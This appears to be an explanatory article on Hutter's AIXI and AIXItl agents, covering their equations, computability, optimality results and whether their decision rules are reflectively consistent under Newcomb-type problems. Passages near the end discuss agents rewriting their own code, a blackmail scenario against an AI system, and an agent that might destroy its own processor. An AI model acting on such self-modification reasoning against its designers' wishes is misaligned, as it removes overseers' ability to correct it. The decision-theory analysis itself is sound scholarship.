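# AIXI, AIXItl and the objection that they are reflectively inconsistent

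## What is AIXI, and how does it choose an action?

AIXI is a mathematical definition of an agent that tries to collect as much reward as possible in an environment it knows nothing about beforehand. The computer scientist Marcus Hutter introduced it in 2000 and developed it in detail in a 2005 book. The name joins "AI" to the Greek letter ξ (xi), Hutter's symbol for the weighted mixture of hypotheses that serves as the agent's beliefs. No computer can run AIXI, so researchers prove theorems about it and use it as a standard for measuring real agents.

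AIXI is meant to supply a precise definition of a problem that computing power alone would not make trivial. Hutter (2003), in *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence*, remarks that unlimited computing power would make chess trivial, because a machine could search every line of play, but not driving a car, because nobody has defined that problem precisely enough for a search to begin. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, has criticised AIXI since 2003 but values it as a definition. Yudkowsky (2015) compares it to the perfect rolling sphere of physics, which is unrealistic but has to be understood before anything more complicated.

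### The loop of actions and percepts

In each cycle of interaction, the agent takes an action, such as moving a limb, and the environment returns a percept, which consists of an observation, such as a camera image, and a numerical reward. The sequence of actions and percepts so far is the history. A policy is a rule that gives an action for every possible history, and the agent's goal is to find the policy with the largest total reward up to some last cycle, called the horizon. Rewards can be rare. For example, a chess-playing agent might receive 1 for winning a game and 0 after every other move, so an agent that maximized only the next reward would play badly.

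Hutter models the agent and the environment as two Turing machines, which are mathematical idealisations of a computer. One computes the agent's policy and the other computes the environment. The agent writes its actions on one shared tape, and the environment writes percepts on another. Each machine also has a work tape that the other can neither read nor alter, and much of the later dispute about AIXI stems from this separation.

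If the agent knew which program the environment was running, it could calculate the result of every sequence of actions and choose the best. But it doesn't know the program. To deal with this uncertainty, Hutter borrowed an idea from Ray Solomonoff, who had published a general theory of prediction in 1964.

### Solomonoff's way of predicting

Solomonoff's problem has no actions in it. Symbols arrive one at a time, and the task is to predict the next. Fix a universal Turing machine U, meaning a machine that can run any program, and consider every program whose output begins with the symbols seen so far. Give each program p the weight $2^{-\ell(p)}$, where $\ell(p)$ is its length in bits, so that each extra bit halves the weight. This weighting is the universal prior. The probability of a string x is then the total weight of the programs that begin by printing it:

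$$M(x) = \sum_{p\,:\,U(p)\text{ begins with }x} 2^{-\ell(p)}$$

The probability that the next symbol is 1 is $M(x1)/M(x)$. The weight $2^{-\ell(p)}$ is the chance that a series of fair coin flips would produce exactly the program p.

Suppose the symbols so far are 01010101. A program that alternates 0 and 1 forever is short. A program that alternates for eight symbols and then prints only 1s also fits, but it has to store the number eight and a second instruction. If that takes ten more bits, the program gets about a thousandth of the shorter program's weight. If the ninth symbol is 0, the longer program is ruled out.

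Solomonoff proved in 1978 that if the symbols come from any computable probability distribution, these predictions converge to the true probabilities, and the expected squared error, summed over all time, is finite. For a deterministic sequence, the number of wrong predictions is at most a multiple of the length of the shortest program that prints the sequence (its Kolmogorov complexity). Changing the universal machine changes this bound only by a constant, because any such machine can run another's programs with an interpreter of fixed length. AIXI has no comparable guarantee, so the choice of machine can matter much more for it.

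### The equation

AIXI replaces programs that merely print with programs that take actions as input and print percepts. Each such program is a hypothesis about the environment, and AIXI's hypothesis class contains all of them. Hutter (2012), in *One Decade of Universal Artificial Intelligence*, writes the action in cycle k in one line:

$$a_k := \arg\max_{a_k}\sum_{o_k r_k}\cdots\max_{a_m}\sum_{o_m r_m}\,[\,r_k+\cdots+r_m\,]\sum_{q\,:\,U(q,\,a_1\ldots a_m)\,=\,o_1r_1\ldots o_mr_m}2^{-\ell(q)}$$

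Here a, o and r stand for actions, observations and rewards, q is a program, and m is the last cycle that counts.

It is easiest to read from the inside out, which means starting at the right. Fix one complete story of the agent's life: every action from cycle 1 to m, and every percept. The part before cycle k has really happened and the rest is imagined. The condition under the last sum picks out each program that prints exactly those percepts when it receives exactly those actions. A program that gets the past wrong fits no such story, so it contributes nothing. Learning in AIXI consists entirely of this elimination, and the surviving programs keep the weights they started with. Adding up $2^{-\ell(q)}$ over the survivors that fit the story gives the weight of the story. (Noisy environments need no separate treatment, because a noisy environment is equivalent to a mixture of deterministic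 ones.)

The square bracket multiplies that weight by the reward the story would bring from now until the horizon. Each sum then averages over the percepts the environment might return, and each maximum picks the best action. The sums and maxima alternate in chronological order. The maximum over the next action stands to the right of the sum over the current percept because the agent will have seen that percept by then and can act on it. A chess program searches its own moves and its opponent's in much the same way, except that it assumes the worst reply, whereas AIXI averages over the possible percepts. Finally, the arg max returns the action with the highest value. The agent performs it, receives a real percept and repeats the calculation.

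AIXI's formula does not divide the weights of the surviving programs by their total. Doing so would turn them into proper probabilities, but it would scale the value of every action equally and so would not change which action AIXI chooses.

Suppose, for example, that one cycle remains and only two programs are consistent with the history so far, one 3 bits long and the other 5. Their weights are 1/8 and 1/32, or 0.8 and 0.2 after normalization. Action L gives a reward of 1 if the 3-bit program is the true environment, and action R gives a reward of 10 if the 5-bit program is. Otherwise, each action gives 0.

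| Action | Pays under the 3-bit program (0.8) | Pays under the 5-bit program (0.2) | Expected reward |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| L | 1 | 0 | 0.8 |
| R | 0 | 10 | 2 |

AIXI picks R, although it will probably get nothing, because R's prize is ten times as large and the simpler hypothesis is only four times as likely.

If L instead gives a reward of 1 under both programs and R gives 4 under the 5-bit program only, then L is better with one cycle left, by an expected reward of 1 to 0.8. With two cycles left, the best plan that starts with L has an expected reward of 2. Starting with R reveals which program is true, so the agent can then choose R again for another 4 or switch to L for 1. That plan has an expected reward of 0.2 × 8 + 0.8 × 1 = 2.4, so AIXI tries R first, without an added bonus for exploring. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind report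 with Hutter among its authors, describes this as an implicit solution to the problem of when to explore: AIXI gathers information where it expects that to increase its reward, and stops once it is certain enough.

### Actions are inputs

In the condition $U(q, a_1\ldots a_m) = o_1r_1\ldots o_mr_m$, the actions are inputs to the program and the percepts are its outputs. So a program never has to predict an action, and an action alone never changes its weight. It loses weight only when a percept contradicts it. In the case above, playing R leaves the weights of 0.8 and 0.2 unchanged, and only the reward that follows can change them.

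AIXI therefore assigns a probability to every percept given the actions, but does not assign one to its own next action. Leike and Hutter (2015) make this point formally in *On the Computability of AIXI*, where an environment is not a joint probability distribution over actions and percepts. AIXI's future actions enter the calculation through the maxima. The formula assumes that in each later cycle the agent will again do whatever then looks best.

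This arrangement is an instance of Cartesian separation, the assumption that agent and environment affect each other only through actions and percepts. It is named after René Descartes, who held that mind and body are distinct substances. LessWrong Wiki's *The Problem with AIXI* describes it as a barrier that lets through only sensory bits and action bits. Wyeth and Hutter (2025), in *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, compare AIXI to a person playing a video game, who watches the screen, presses buttons and certainly does not believe that the game is simulating the player. Nothing that happens in the game can overwrite the player's policy. A physical machine has no such protection, because its memory and processor are objects in the world that other objects can reach.

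AIXI can represent a body. A program q can contain a robot with a battery and with arms that move on command, since all of that is computable. Hutter imagines AIXI as the brain of ASIMO, Honda's humanoid robot, with the battery level as part of the reward. But the separation between agent and environment leaves out the process that chooses the actions.

Hutter calls AIXI an agent "embedded in an arbitrary unknown environment", meaning only that the two tapes connect the agent and the environment. Later writers use "embedded agent" for an agent whose own computation is part of the environment, and AIXI is not embedded in that sense.

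### Why no computer can run it

Evaluating the innermost sum requires knowing which programs print the given percepts. Some programs run forever without printing anything more, and no general procedure can distinguish these from programs that are just slow. One can run all programs in parallel and add each program's weight when it prints the right percepts. The running total then approaches the true value from below, but one never knows how much is still missing.

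Hutter accordingly called AIXI "only limit-computable". This means that an algorithm could give a provisional answer, keep revising it and eventually settle on the right one, but with no way to determine when it had settled. Leike and Hutter found that AIXI is even harder to compute than this, for two reasons. The first is that two actions can have exactly the same value. Either will then do, but their estimated values may keep overtaking each other forever, and no finite calculation can confirm the tie. The second reason arises when the horizon is infinite and the agent discounts distant rewards. Hutter's original formula for the value of a policy then counts only futures in which the interaction never ends, and it is hard to verify that an interaction will never end.

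Under the original formula, AIXI with an infinite horizon is not limit-computable, even if its actions only need to be close to the best. Leike and Hutter fix this with a recursive formula for value. An agent that uses it and accepts any action within a small margin ε of the best is limit-computable. So is a near-optimal agent with a finite lifetime. They prove that the exact finite-lifetime agent in the equation above is incomputable, but their bounds don't settle whether it is limit-computable.

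People have still built working approximations of AIXI. One, MC-AIXI-CTW, combines a data-compression method with a search that samples possible futures. It learned to play tic-tac-toe, a simplified poker and a version of Pac-Man without being told the rules. Hutter's computable variant, AIXItl, limits running time and program length.

### In what sense AIXI is optimal

In 2003 Hutter offered "strong arguments" that AIXI is the most intelligent unbiased agent possible. He proved the narrower claim that no agent has a higher expected reward than AIXI when averaged over all computable environments, weighted by the universal prior. Genewein and colleagues call this the precise sense in which AIXI is optimal. In 2007 Shane Legg and Hutter turned the same average into a measure of intelligence, on which AIXI has the top score by definition.

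Hutter also proved that AIXI is Pareto optimal, meaning that no other policy does at least as well in every computable environment and strictly better in at least one. Another theorem shows that AIXI learns to predict the rewards of the policy it follows, but it does not cover actions that AIXI never tries.

No agent could do well in every environment. For example, in one possible environment, taking action 0 first leads to full reward forever and taking action 1 first leads to none, while in another the effects are reversed. Whichever action an agent takes first, it would get no reward in one of them.

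*Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (Leike and Hutter, 2015) undermines most of what these theorems had seemed to offer. For prediction, as above, changing the universal machine adds at most a constant to the bound on total error. The paper shows that AIXI can have no such guarantee, and its main example is the "dogmatic prior".

For any computable policy, such as "do nothing", one can design a universal machine on which a particular environment has a very short program. This environment behaves like AIXI's ordinary mixture of hypotheses as long as the agent obeys the policy, and gives zero reward forever after the first disobedience. If the machine gives this environment about 99% of the weight, disobedience can be worth at most about 0.0099, on a scale where the greatest possible reward is 1. AIXI will therefore obey as long as it expects more than 0.01 from obeying. Experience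 won't change this, because while AIXI obeys, the punishing environment predicts the same percepts as the ordinary mixture, so no observation can count against it.

An agent sees only the results of the actions it takes, so a bad prior can keep it from ever taking the informative ones. Prediction avoids this problem because the predictor sees the next symbol whatever it guessed, and the effect of a bad prior fades as it sees more symbols.

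The consequences for the optimality results are severe. An AIXI built on a rigged machine can score as close as one likes to the minimum when the intelligence measure uses an ordinary machine. With the right machine, "do nothing" comes within a hair of the maximum. Pareto optimality turns out to be empty, because every policy has it. For any policy and any rival that supposedly beats it, there is a computable environment that waits until the two first act differently and then pays full reward to the one and nothing to the other. Leike and Hutter conclude that AIXI is a relative theory, dependent on the choice of machine. (Hutter, it should be said, is here undermining his own theorems.)

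The rigged machines are contrived, but it is hard to say what makes a machine natural. One test is to require that the machine and an ordinary one can each imitate the other with a short interpreter, but this doesn't obviously exclude the dogmatic machine. With ε at one thousandth, the dogmatic machine needs only about ten extra bits to imitate the ordinary one, and the ordinary one can imitate it with a short interpreter whenever the dogma is simple. The test also requires choosing an ordinary machine first, and which machines count as ordinary is what is in dispute.

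Another reply is to make the agent explore more than is optimal given its beliefs. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) mentions Thompson sampling, in which the agent draws a hypothesis at random according to its weight and acts for a while as though it were true. This helps in the long run, but Leike and Hutter point out that BayesExp, an agent with a similar long-run guarantee, has to take exploratory actions that it knows are very likely to be extremely harmful or dangerous.

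The remaining claim is that, given a universal machine, AIXI maximises expected reward under that machine's weights. This claim is about how well AIXI acts on its beliefs, and the charge of reflective inconsistency is an objection to this claim, whichever machine we use.

Critics argue that when an environment responds to the agent's policy or code as well as its actions, AIXI and AIXItl can earn less than an agent with a different decision rule. They also argue that, by its own standard of expected reward, AIXI would prefer to have been that agent.

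## What is AIXItl, and what does it guarantee?

AIXItl is Hutter's version of AIXI for a finite computer, where t limits computing time per cycle and l limits program length. Hutter applies these limits to the policies that the agent chooses among, while many descriptions apply them to the programs that model the environment. Some objections to AIXItl work against only one of these two versions.

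Hutter assumes that some program of reasonable length and speed behaves intelligently, an assumption he regards as the basis of all AI research. Suppose this program has l bits and takes t steps per cycle. Ideally, one would build an agent that also takes t steps and does at least as well as every program within those limits. Such an agent may not exist, so Hutter settles for one that is slower by a constant factor. It runs every program of up to l bits and acts on the best suggestion. Hutter compares this to monkeys at typewriters, one of which eventually writes Shakespeare, where the difficulty is recognising which one.

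### Policies that rate themselves

The natural measure of a policy p in cycle k is the reward that AIXI would expect from following it:

$$V_k^{p}=\sum_{q}2^{-\ell(q)}\,[\,r_k^{pq}+\cdots+r_m^{pq}\,]$$

The sum covers every environment program q that reproduces the history so far, and $r_i^{pq}$ is the reward in cycle i when p and q interact. No algorithm can compute V exactly, for the same reason that none can compute AIXI. Hutter therefore has each candidate policy print a rating $w_k$, its own estimate of V, along with its action.

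A program that printed "one billion" in every cycle would win every comparison. To prevent this, Hutter requires each policy to be a "valid approximation", which means that its rating never exceeds its actual value ($w_k \le V_k^p$) in any cycle, after any possible history. A policy is admitted only if there is a formal proof that it meets this condition.

A program can have a provable lower bound on a quantity that no program can compute. Rewards in Hutter's construction are never negative, so leaving environment programs out of the sum can only make it smaller. A policy can run a few short environment programs, keep those that reproduce the history, and add up their weighted rewards. The total is a lower bound on the full sum, and it rises as the policy runs more programs. Hutter shows that, given enough time, provably valid ratings can come arbitrarily close to the value of the best possible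 policy.

In the earlier example, L pays 1 under a 3-bit program and R pays 10 under a 5-bit program. Without normalization, L is worth 1/8, or 0.125, and R is worth 10/32, or about 0.31. A policy that plays L can justify a rating of 0.125 by running the 3-bit program. A policy that plays R must establish what the 5-bit program does to justify a rating of 0.31. If that program is too slow to run in t steps, and no provably equivalent faster program is available, R gets a rating of 0. AIXItl then plays L, although AIXI would play R.

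### The algorithm

AIXItl carries out the first three steps once, before it acts, and repeats the others in every cycle:

1. Write out every binary string of length $l_P$, a third limit, and read each one as a proof in a fixed formal system. Keep every policy that some string proves never to overrate itself.
2. Discard the policies longer than l bits.
3. Allow each remaining policy t steps per cycle. If it does not finish in time, stop it, set its rating to 0 and give it an arbitrary action.
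4. Run all the policies on the actual history.
5. Perform the action of the policy with the highest rating.
6. Receive the next percept and return to step 4.

Each policy keeps its work tape from one cycle to the next, so it can build on earlier calculations. It must also be able to continue from a history in which the agent followed other policies.

Proving validity is easy for some policies. For example, a policy can check its own rating in each cycle and print 0 whenever the check fails, so the proof only has to show that the policy contains such a check.

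### What the theorem covers

Let p be any policy of at most l bits that takes at most t steps per cycle, and suppose that a proof of length at most $l_P$ shows that p never overrates itself. Hutter proved that AIXItl's rating is then at least as high as p's in every cycle and after every history. He calls this being "effectively more or equally intelligent" than p. The result follows almost immediately because p is one of the candidates and AIXItl's rating is the highest among them.

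Summaries tend to omit the condition about proofs. The abstract of Hutter's *Towards a Universal Theory of Artificial Intelligence based on Algorithmic Probability* leaves it out, calling the agent "superior to any other time t and length l bounded agent". A contributor quoted in *AGI Mail-archiv (excerpt on AIXI)*, a collection of mailing-list messages, wrote that, "loosely speaking", AIXItl is provably as intelligent as any other program of bounded length, up to constant factors.

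A superb chess program could print a rating of 0 beside every move. Zero is never an overestimate, so the program can satisfy the theorem's conditions, but the theorem then guarantees only that AIXItl rates itself at 0 or more, not that it plays chess as well as the program does. Hutter doubts that a complex policy could produce good actions without some process of justifying them, but concedes that the justification might not translate into a useful bound on V. There may also be policies that never overrate themselves but are left off the list because no proof of this is short enough.

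The theorem also compares ratings rather than rewards. Suppose policy A has a rating of 10 and would earn that much if the agent followed it to the end. In the next cycle A runs out of time, so its rating falls to 0, and AIXItl switches to policy B, which has a rating of 1. No policy has overrated itself, yet AIXItl may earn 1 where A would have earned 10. Hutter discusses a related problem in chess, where it is hard to take over another player's game halfway through. He expects less trouble when the switch comes between games.

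AIXItl uses a theorem prover to certify that no candidate overrates itself. Yudkowsky has called this part "magical", but in principle it is a mechanical procedure that checks finitely many strings. It is still unrealistic, both in how much computation it needs and in requiring good policies to come with short proofs of high ratings.

### The cost

Each cycle takes on the order of $t\cdot 2^{l}$ steps, so adding one bit to l doubles the time. With l = 100 and t = 1,000,000, that is about 10³⁶ steps. A computer performing a billion billion steps per second would need about 40 billion years for one cycle, roughly three times the age of the universe. Few useful policies would fit in 100 bits, which is only about a dozen characters of text.

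The search for proofs takes on the order of $l_P^2\cdot 2^{l_P}$ steps, or about 10³⁰⁷ if $l_P$ is 1,000. The search runs only once, but a proof about a policy is normally much longer than the policy itself, so the search takes more steps than any reasonable number of cycles would.

AIXItl's own program, by contrast, is short. It consists of fixed instructions and the three limits, and its length grows only with the logarithm of their product. So AIXItl can easily meet the length limit it imposes on its candidates, but it exceeds their time limit by a factor of about $2^l$, which puts it outside the class of agents in the theorem. The theorem doesn't guarantee that AIXItl beats a different design with the same 10³⁶ steps per cycle, or that it does well against its own copy, which no candidate policy has time to simulate.

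### AIXI's standard of value

The limits on policies don't change V. The sum still includes environment programs of every length and running time, and each program still takes actions as input and returns percepts. AIXItl therefore models what an action can do in the same way as AIXI.

This holds even if some candidates reason differently. One policy might, for instance, assume when choosing its action that a copy elsewhere will make the same choice. But its rating can include only reward that is provable under AIXI's sum. If the sum undervalues the action, the policy gets a low rating and loses the vote, however well it would have done. More computing power would not fix this if, as Hutter expects, AIXItl's behaviour approaches AIXI's as the three limits grow.

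### The other agent called AIXItl

Yudkowsky, on Arbital and in an Alignment Forum wiki entry, describes AIXItl as an agent that considers only hypotheses of bounded length that it can compute within a bounded time. This description places the limits on the environment programs. *Approaches to Artificial General Intelligence* (2022) and Katayama's *Computable Variants of AIXI which are More Powerful than AIXItl* (2018) describe AIXItl the same way. *From Grind to Grasp* (2026) mentions that Hutter considers both kinds of limit.

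Hutter defines the environment-bounded agent as a first attempt, then rejects it. The agent needs no proofs. It averages over all environment programs within the limits and plans by searching every sequence of actions and percepts up to the horizon. With two possible actions, two possible percepts and 20 cycles to go, there are about 10¹² sequences, which would raise the 10³⁶ steps above to about 10⁴⁸. Hutter expects the agent to outperform rivals that plan by the same exhaustive search within a single environment model. In chess, such a rival with a reasonable time limit is "a very poor player", so beating it is not much of an achievement.

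Hutter's first report on AIXI, *A Theory of Universal Artificial Intelligence based on Algorithmic Complexity*, already describes the proof-based agent, including the validity test and the vote. Notation may have added to the confusion, because the report writes this agent as AIξ with t and l as superscripts, and Hutter later used the same symbol for the environment-bounded agent.

| | Hutter's AIXItl | Environment-bounded version |
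| --- | --- | --- |
| What l and t limit | Policies | Environment programs |
| Environments that need more than t steps per cycle | Count towards V, but candidates may be unable to prove anything about them | Excluded, though simpler programs may approximate them |
| Needs proofs about ratings | Yes | No |
| Treats actions only as inputs | Yes | Yes |

Katayama objects that a limit on program length is awkward when nobody knows the size of the universe beforehand. This objection applies to the environment-bounded version, since V in Hutter's AIXItl has no such limit. Katayama's own agent, UCAI, allows environment programs of any length but writes them in a language whose programs always halt, so it can calculate the value of each action to any desired precision. Katayama also randomises the last digits of the prior weights so that exact ties occur with probability zero.

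Yudkowsky has also objected that a world with enough computing power to run AIXItl could also run other programs of similar size, which AIXItl could not model. The environment-bounded version excludes such worlds, although it could still treat the parts it cannot compute as random. Hutter's AIXItl has a more practical problem, which is that AIXI's sum includes programs that simulate AIXItl, since AIXItl is computable, but no candidate policy has time to run them.

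### The SHA-512 game

*How to make AIXI-tl incapable of learning*, a forum post, describes a game aimed at the proof-based agent. The game uses SHA-512, a standard function that turns any data into a 512-bit string and is designed to be practically impossible to reverse. In each round, the player sees a random-looking 512-bit string h and presses a button marked 0 or 1. The player then sees a 256-bit string s whose SHA-512 value is h. Pressing 1 earns a dollar. The strings don't affect the payment, so the player should press 1 every time.

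The post argues informally that AIXI would usually do this. After several rounds, the shortest programs that reproduce the history store each s, which takes 256 bits per round, and calculate h from it. A program that stored both strings would need 768 bits per round, so after ten rounds it would be 5,120 bits longer and have almost no weight. The short programs can also contain the simple rule that pressing 1 gives a reward.

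AIXItl runs into trouble mid-round, when it can see h but not s. Before a policy can count one of those short programs towards its rating, it must prove that the program reproduces the whole history, including the latest h. That means proving that h is the SHA-512 hash of some 256-bit string. At most one in $2^{256}$ of all 512-bit strings is such a hash, and the only evident way to prove that h is one is to find s, which could take about 10⁷⁷ attempts.

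The policy can fall back on programs that calculate h in all the earlier rounds and store only the latest h as raw data. But such a program has to identify the present round by its number, and another program of this kind could also reverse the payment in that round without contradicting any earlier round. When the round ends and pressing 0 has paid nothing, that program is eliminated, but a new one with the next round's number replaces it. If the reversing programs happen to have shorter code on the universal machine, AIXItl may press 0 forever.

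The post attributes this to a failure to handle logical uncertainty, which is uncertainty about facts that follow from what one knows but that one has not had time to derive. A sensible player would assume that the latest h is a SHA-512 value like all the previous ones, but AIXItl cannot give its policies credit for an assumption that is only very likely.

One commenter replied that the link between h and s is irrelevant to the payment, so an AIXItl that failed here would also fail if both strings were pure noise. But with pure noise, the best programs treat every round alike. In the SHA-512 game, programs that treat every round as noise are thousands of bits longer than programs that single out the present round, so the shorter programs dominate the ratings.

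The argument still depends on an odd universal machine. On an ordinary machine, a program needs an extra instruction to reverse the rewards. If that instruction adds ten bits, the programs in which pressing 1 is rewarded have about a thousand times as much weight as the reversed ones, so AIXItl presses 1.

The game's strings also have to be too long for AIXItl's candidates to contain, which the post does not mention. AIXItl runs all of its candidates in every cycle, so if l leaves room for a 256-bit guess on top of a sensible policy, one candidate will happen to contain the correct s. That candidate can calculate the SHA-512 value of its guess, check that it matches h, and then count the short programs. If t and $l_P$ are also large enough, its rating will far exceed the others and AIXItl will press 1. With l = 100 there is no room for the guess, and for a larger l, longer strings and a longer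 hash could restore the difficulty.

The environment-bounded version avoids the problem differently. Hutter builds it from probabilistic programs, and a short, fast program can treat both strings as coin flips in every round and still learn that pressing 1 earns reward.

The SHA-512 game responds only to the button the agent presses, and AIXI plays it well. So if AIXItl loses, the cause is its reliance on proofs, not the view of actions it shares with AIXI.

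## What does it mean for an agent to be reflectively inconsistent?

A decision rule is reflectively inconsistent if an agent following it would, by the rule's own standard, choose to replace it with a different rule. To test a rule, imagine an agent that follows it and can rewrite its own program without penalty. The agent uses its present rule to compare all the rules it might follow from now on. If it picks one that would act differently, the present rule is reflectively inconsistent.

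Yudkowsky used the term in a 2010 paper on decision theory, and philosophers have other names for much the same thing. Soares and Fallenstein (2015), in *Toward Idealized Decision Theory*, borrow two of them, "unstable under reflection" and "not self-recommending", from Brian Skyrms and Christopher Meacham. An agent can have harmless reasons to rewrite itself, such as making its code faster. It counts as reflectively inconsistent only if it would rewrite itself because of the choices its decision rule leads to.

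### Newcomb's problem

The usual example is a puzzle that the physicist William Newcomb devised and the philosopher Robert Nozick published in 1969. In the version in *Functional Decision Theory* (Yudkowsky and Soares, 2017), an agent finds two boxes. Box A is transparent and holds $1,000. Box B is opaque and holds either $1,000,000 or nothing. A predictor who has been right 99% of the time put the million in box B if she expected the agent to take only that box, and otherwise left it empty. She has already gone. The agent can take box B alone ("one-boxing") or both boxes ("two-boxing").

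Two theories of rational choice give different answers. Evidential decision theory (EDT) judges an action by what is probable given that the agent takes it. It multiplies the value U of each outcome o by the probability of o given action a:

$$\sum_o U(o)\,P(o\mid a)$$

Causal decision theory (CDT) judges an action by what it would cause. It uses the probability that o would result if the agent were to do a:

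$$\sum_o U(o)\,P(a\;\square\!\!\rightarrow o)$$

One works out this second probability by holding the past fixed, changing only the action, and following the effects forward. Arbital's *Introduction to Logical Decision Theory for Analytic Philosophers* illustrates the difference with the Kennedy assassination. If Oswald didn't shoot Kennedy, somebody else did, but it doesn't follow that if Oswald hadn't shot Kennedy, somebody else would have.

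Wolfgang Schwarz's textbook *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* traces the disagreement between EDT and CDT to the table of states and actions, which one draws up before calculating anything. The states should be independent of the actions, which EDT takes to mean probabilistic independence and CDT takes to mean causal independence. Whether box B is full is causally but not probabilistically independent of the agent's choice.

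An EDT agent values one-boxing at 0.99 × $1,000,000 = $990,000 and two-boxing at 0.01 × $1,000,000 + $1,000 = $11,000, so it takes one box. A CDT agent starts from some probability p that box B is already full, and its choice doesn't change p. Two-boxing is worth $1,000 more than one-boxing for every value of p, so the CDT agent takes both boxes and usually leaves with $1,000.

This doesn't make EDT the better theory. In the smoking lesion problem, a lesion causes both a love of smoking and lung cancer, and smoking itself is harmless. An EDT agent refuses to smoke because smoking would be evidence that it has the lesion, although refusing can't remove the lesion. The philosopher David Lewis called this "an irrational policy of managing the news", and this objection is a large part of why many philosophers prefer CDT.

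### Before and after the prediction

Now suppose a CDT agent hears about the game a day before the predictor examines its program, and can rewrite itself in the meantime. The predictor will study whatever program she finds, so a rewrite today causes a different prediction tomorrow, and the agent counts that effect like any other effect of its actions.

| When the CDT agent calculates | One-boxing | Two-boxing |
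| --- | --- | --- |
| Before the prediction, choosing what kind of agent to be | $990,000 | $11,000 |
| After the prediction, choosing an action | p × $1,000,000 | p × $1,000,000 + $1,000 |

The agent rewrites itself as a one-boxer before the prediction, and it would pay up to $979,000 for the opportunity. An agent that missed the opportunity takes both boxes. With these prizes, the predictor's accuracy only has to exceed 50.05% for the rewrite to increase the agent's expected winnings.

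EDT has no trouble here, but it fails the same test in Parfit's hitchhiker, which goes back to the philosopher Derek Parfit. A driver finds the agent dying in the desert and offers a lift to town in return for $1,000 on arrival. The driver is selfish and very good at detecting lies. Once in town, the agent gains nothing by paying, and paying tells it nothing new about its survival, so CDT and EDT agents would both keep the money. The driver can see this and leaves them in the desert. Either agent, while still in the desert, would have rewritten itself as one that pays if it could.

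### What a CDT agent would turn itself into

A CDT agent that can rewrite its own code will fix only part of the problem. Suppose the predictor reads the agent's program at 6:00, the agent can rewrite itself at 7:00, and it faces the boxes at 8:00. At 7:00, the agent treats the contents of box B as settled, so it concludes that becoming a one-boxer in this game would forfeit $1,000 and change nothing else. It therefore writes a successor that one-boxes if the predictor examined the program after 7:00 and two-boxes if she examined it earlier. The predictor foresaw this at 6:00, so she left box B empty.

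Arbital's *Son of CDT* calls the time of the rewrite, 7:00, "a special moment of magical significance" for the successor. That time matters only because a CDT agent reasoning at 7:00 could not affect anything earlier, not because of anything in the game or the prizes.

An agent that wrote a plain one-boxing rule at 7:00 would find the million waiting 99% of the time, because the predictor predicted at 6:00 what the agent would do. A CDT agent ignores this connection when deciding, since its decision at 7:00 doesn't cause the prediction at 6:00. An agent that took the connection into account would have one-boxed without rewriting itself.

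The exception also depends on the agent being free to write it. If the only alternative to remaining a CDT agent were to one-box in every game, the agent would probably choose to one-box. It calculates that doing so gains it $979,000 in one game where the prediction has not yet been made, enough to cover a loss of $1,000 in each of 979 games where it has.

Soares and Fallenstein show how much the blind spot could cost with a case they call Retro Blackmail. A researcher known for honesty has a copy of a wealthy AI system's original code. The researcher can release a virus that will cost each of them $150 million unless the system pays $100 million, and will release it only if confident that the system would pay. The system has a chance to rewrite itself so that it would refuse, after the researcher gets the code but before the researcher decides whether to release the virus.

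A system disposed to take that chance to rewrite itself would never face the virus, because the researcher could predict from the original code that it would refuse to pay. But a CDT system treats the researcher's prediction as being about a separate copy, which its own rewrite can't influence. If the copy would pay, the virus is coming anyway, and paying $100 million is better than losing $150 million, so the system declines the rewrite. Under some causal models, it would pay $49 million to avoid the rewrite.

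The successor that CDT builds is itself reflectively consistent. It judges every later choice by effects counted from 7:00, and no other rule does better by that measure. But it still loses to anyone who studied the agent before 7:00, so reflective consistency doesn't guarantee doing well. Even an absurd rule can be reflectively consistent. Yudkowsky and Soares mention one that picks whichever option comes first in the alphabet. An agent using that rule to choose between "keep" and "replace" would keep it forever.

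### Time inconsistency

An agent can also want to bind its future self for a different reason, which is that its preferences will change. This is called time inconsistency. *Time Consistent Discounting* (Lattimore and Hutter, 2011) gives the example of people who prefer $110 in 31 days to $100 in 30 days. Thirty days later, many of the same people would rather have $100 today than $110 tomorrow.

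Write $d^k_t$ for the weight that an agent at time k gives to a reward at time t. Lattimore and Hutter prove that the agent never revises its plans for this reason, in any environment of the kind they consider, exactly when for each k there is a number $\alpha_k$ such that

$$d^k_t=\alpha_k\,d^1_t\quad\text{for all } t\ge k$$

The agent may care less about everything as it ages, but the ratio between the weights of any two future rewards has to stay the same. Geometric discounting, where each further step of delay multiplies the weight by the same factor, meets this condition, and it is the only scheme that does if weights depend on delay alone. A fixed lifetime, with full weight up to a set last step and none afterwards, also meets it. Hyperbolic discounting, which economists often use to model human impatience, does not, and neither does a constant horizon, where the agent always looks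 the same number of steps ahead.

Time inconsistency can leave an agent with no reward at all. Lattimore and Hutter describe an agent with a two-step horizon that can collect a single reward at any step, and the reward grows a little with each step it waits. At every step it prefers to wait once more and collect at the next, so it never collects. *Sequential Extensions of Causal and Evidential Decision Theory* (2015) describes time inconsistency as "an artifact of bad planning", because the agent wrongly anticipates its own actions.

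AIXI with a fixed last cycle m has a fixed lifetime, so it is time-consistent in this sense, but it is still open to the charge of reflective inconsistency. Newcomb's problem has a single payout, and any discount on it reduces the value of one-boxing and two-boxing in the same proportion. The CDT agent wants the same money before and after the prediction, but once the prediction is made, it starts holding the contents of box B fixed when it imagines acting differently.

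Lattimore and Hutter's theorem can't rule this out, because it covers only environments whose percepts depend on the history of actions and percepts, where nobody reads the agent's policy. A better discount scheme fixes time inconsistency, but a CDT agent in Newcomb's problem would need a different way of working out what its action changes.

### Three complaints about AIXI

Critics object that AIXI would choose another decision rule for itself, that it can't represent itself, and that it ignores threats to its body. These objections are easy to confuse, but only the first is a charge of reflective inconsistency in the strict sense.

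The objection that AIXI cannot represent itself is separate from the objection that it is reflectively inconsistent. The first concerns AIXI's hypothesis class, in which no program contains an exact copy of AIXI because AIXI is incomputable. But even a perfect self-model would not guarantee reflective consistency, since a causal decision theory (CDT) agent can know its own program exactly and still take both boxes in Newcomb's problem. Nor is a self-model always necessary, because an agent without one might have a decision rule that it would never want to change.

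AIXI's equation includes an action for every cycle up to the last, whatever happens to the machine that is supposed to choose those actions. An agent that plans this way might crush its own processor. It would be badly mistaken about the world, but it would see nothing to fix by its own standard, so it wouldn't recommend replacing its rule. Its designers would want to replace the rule, but for their own reasons.

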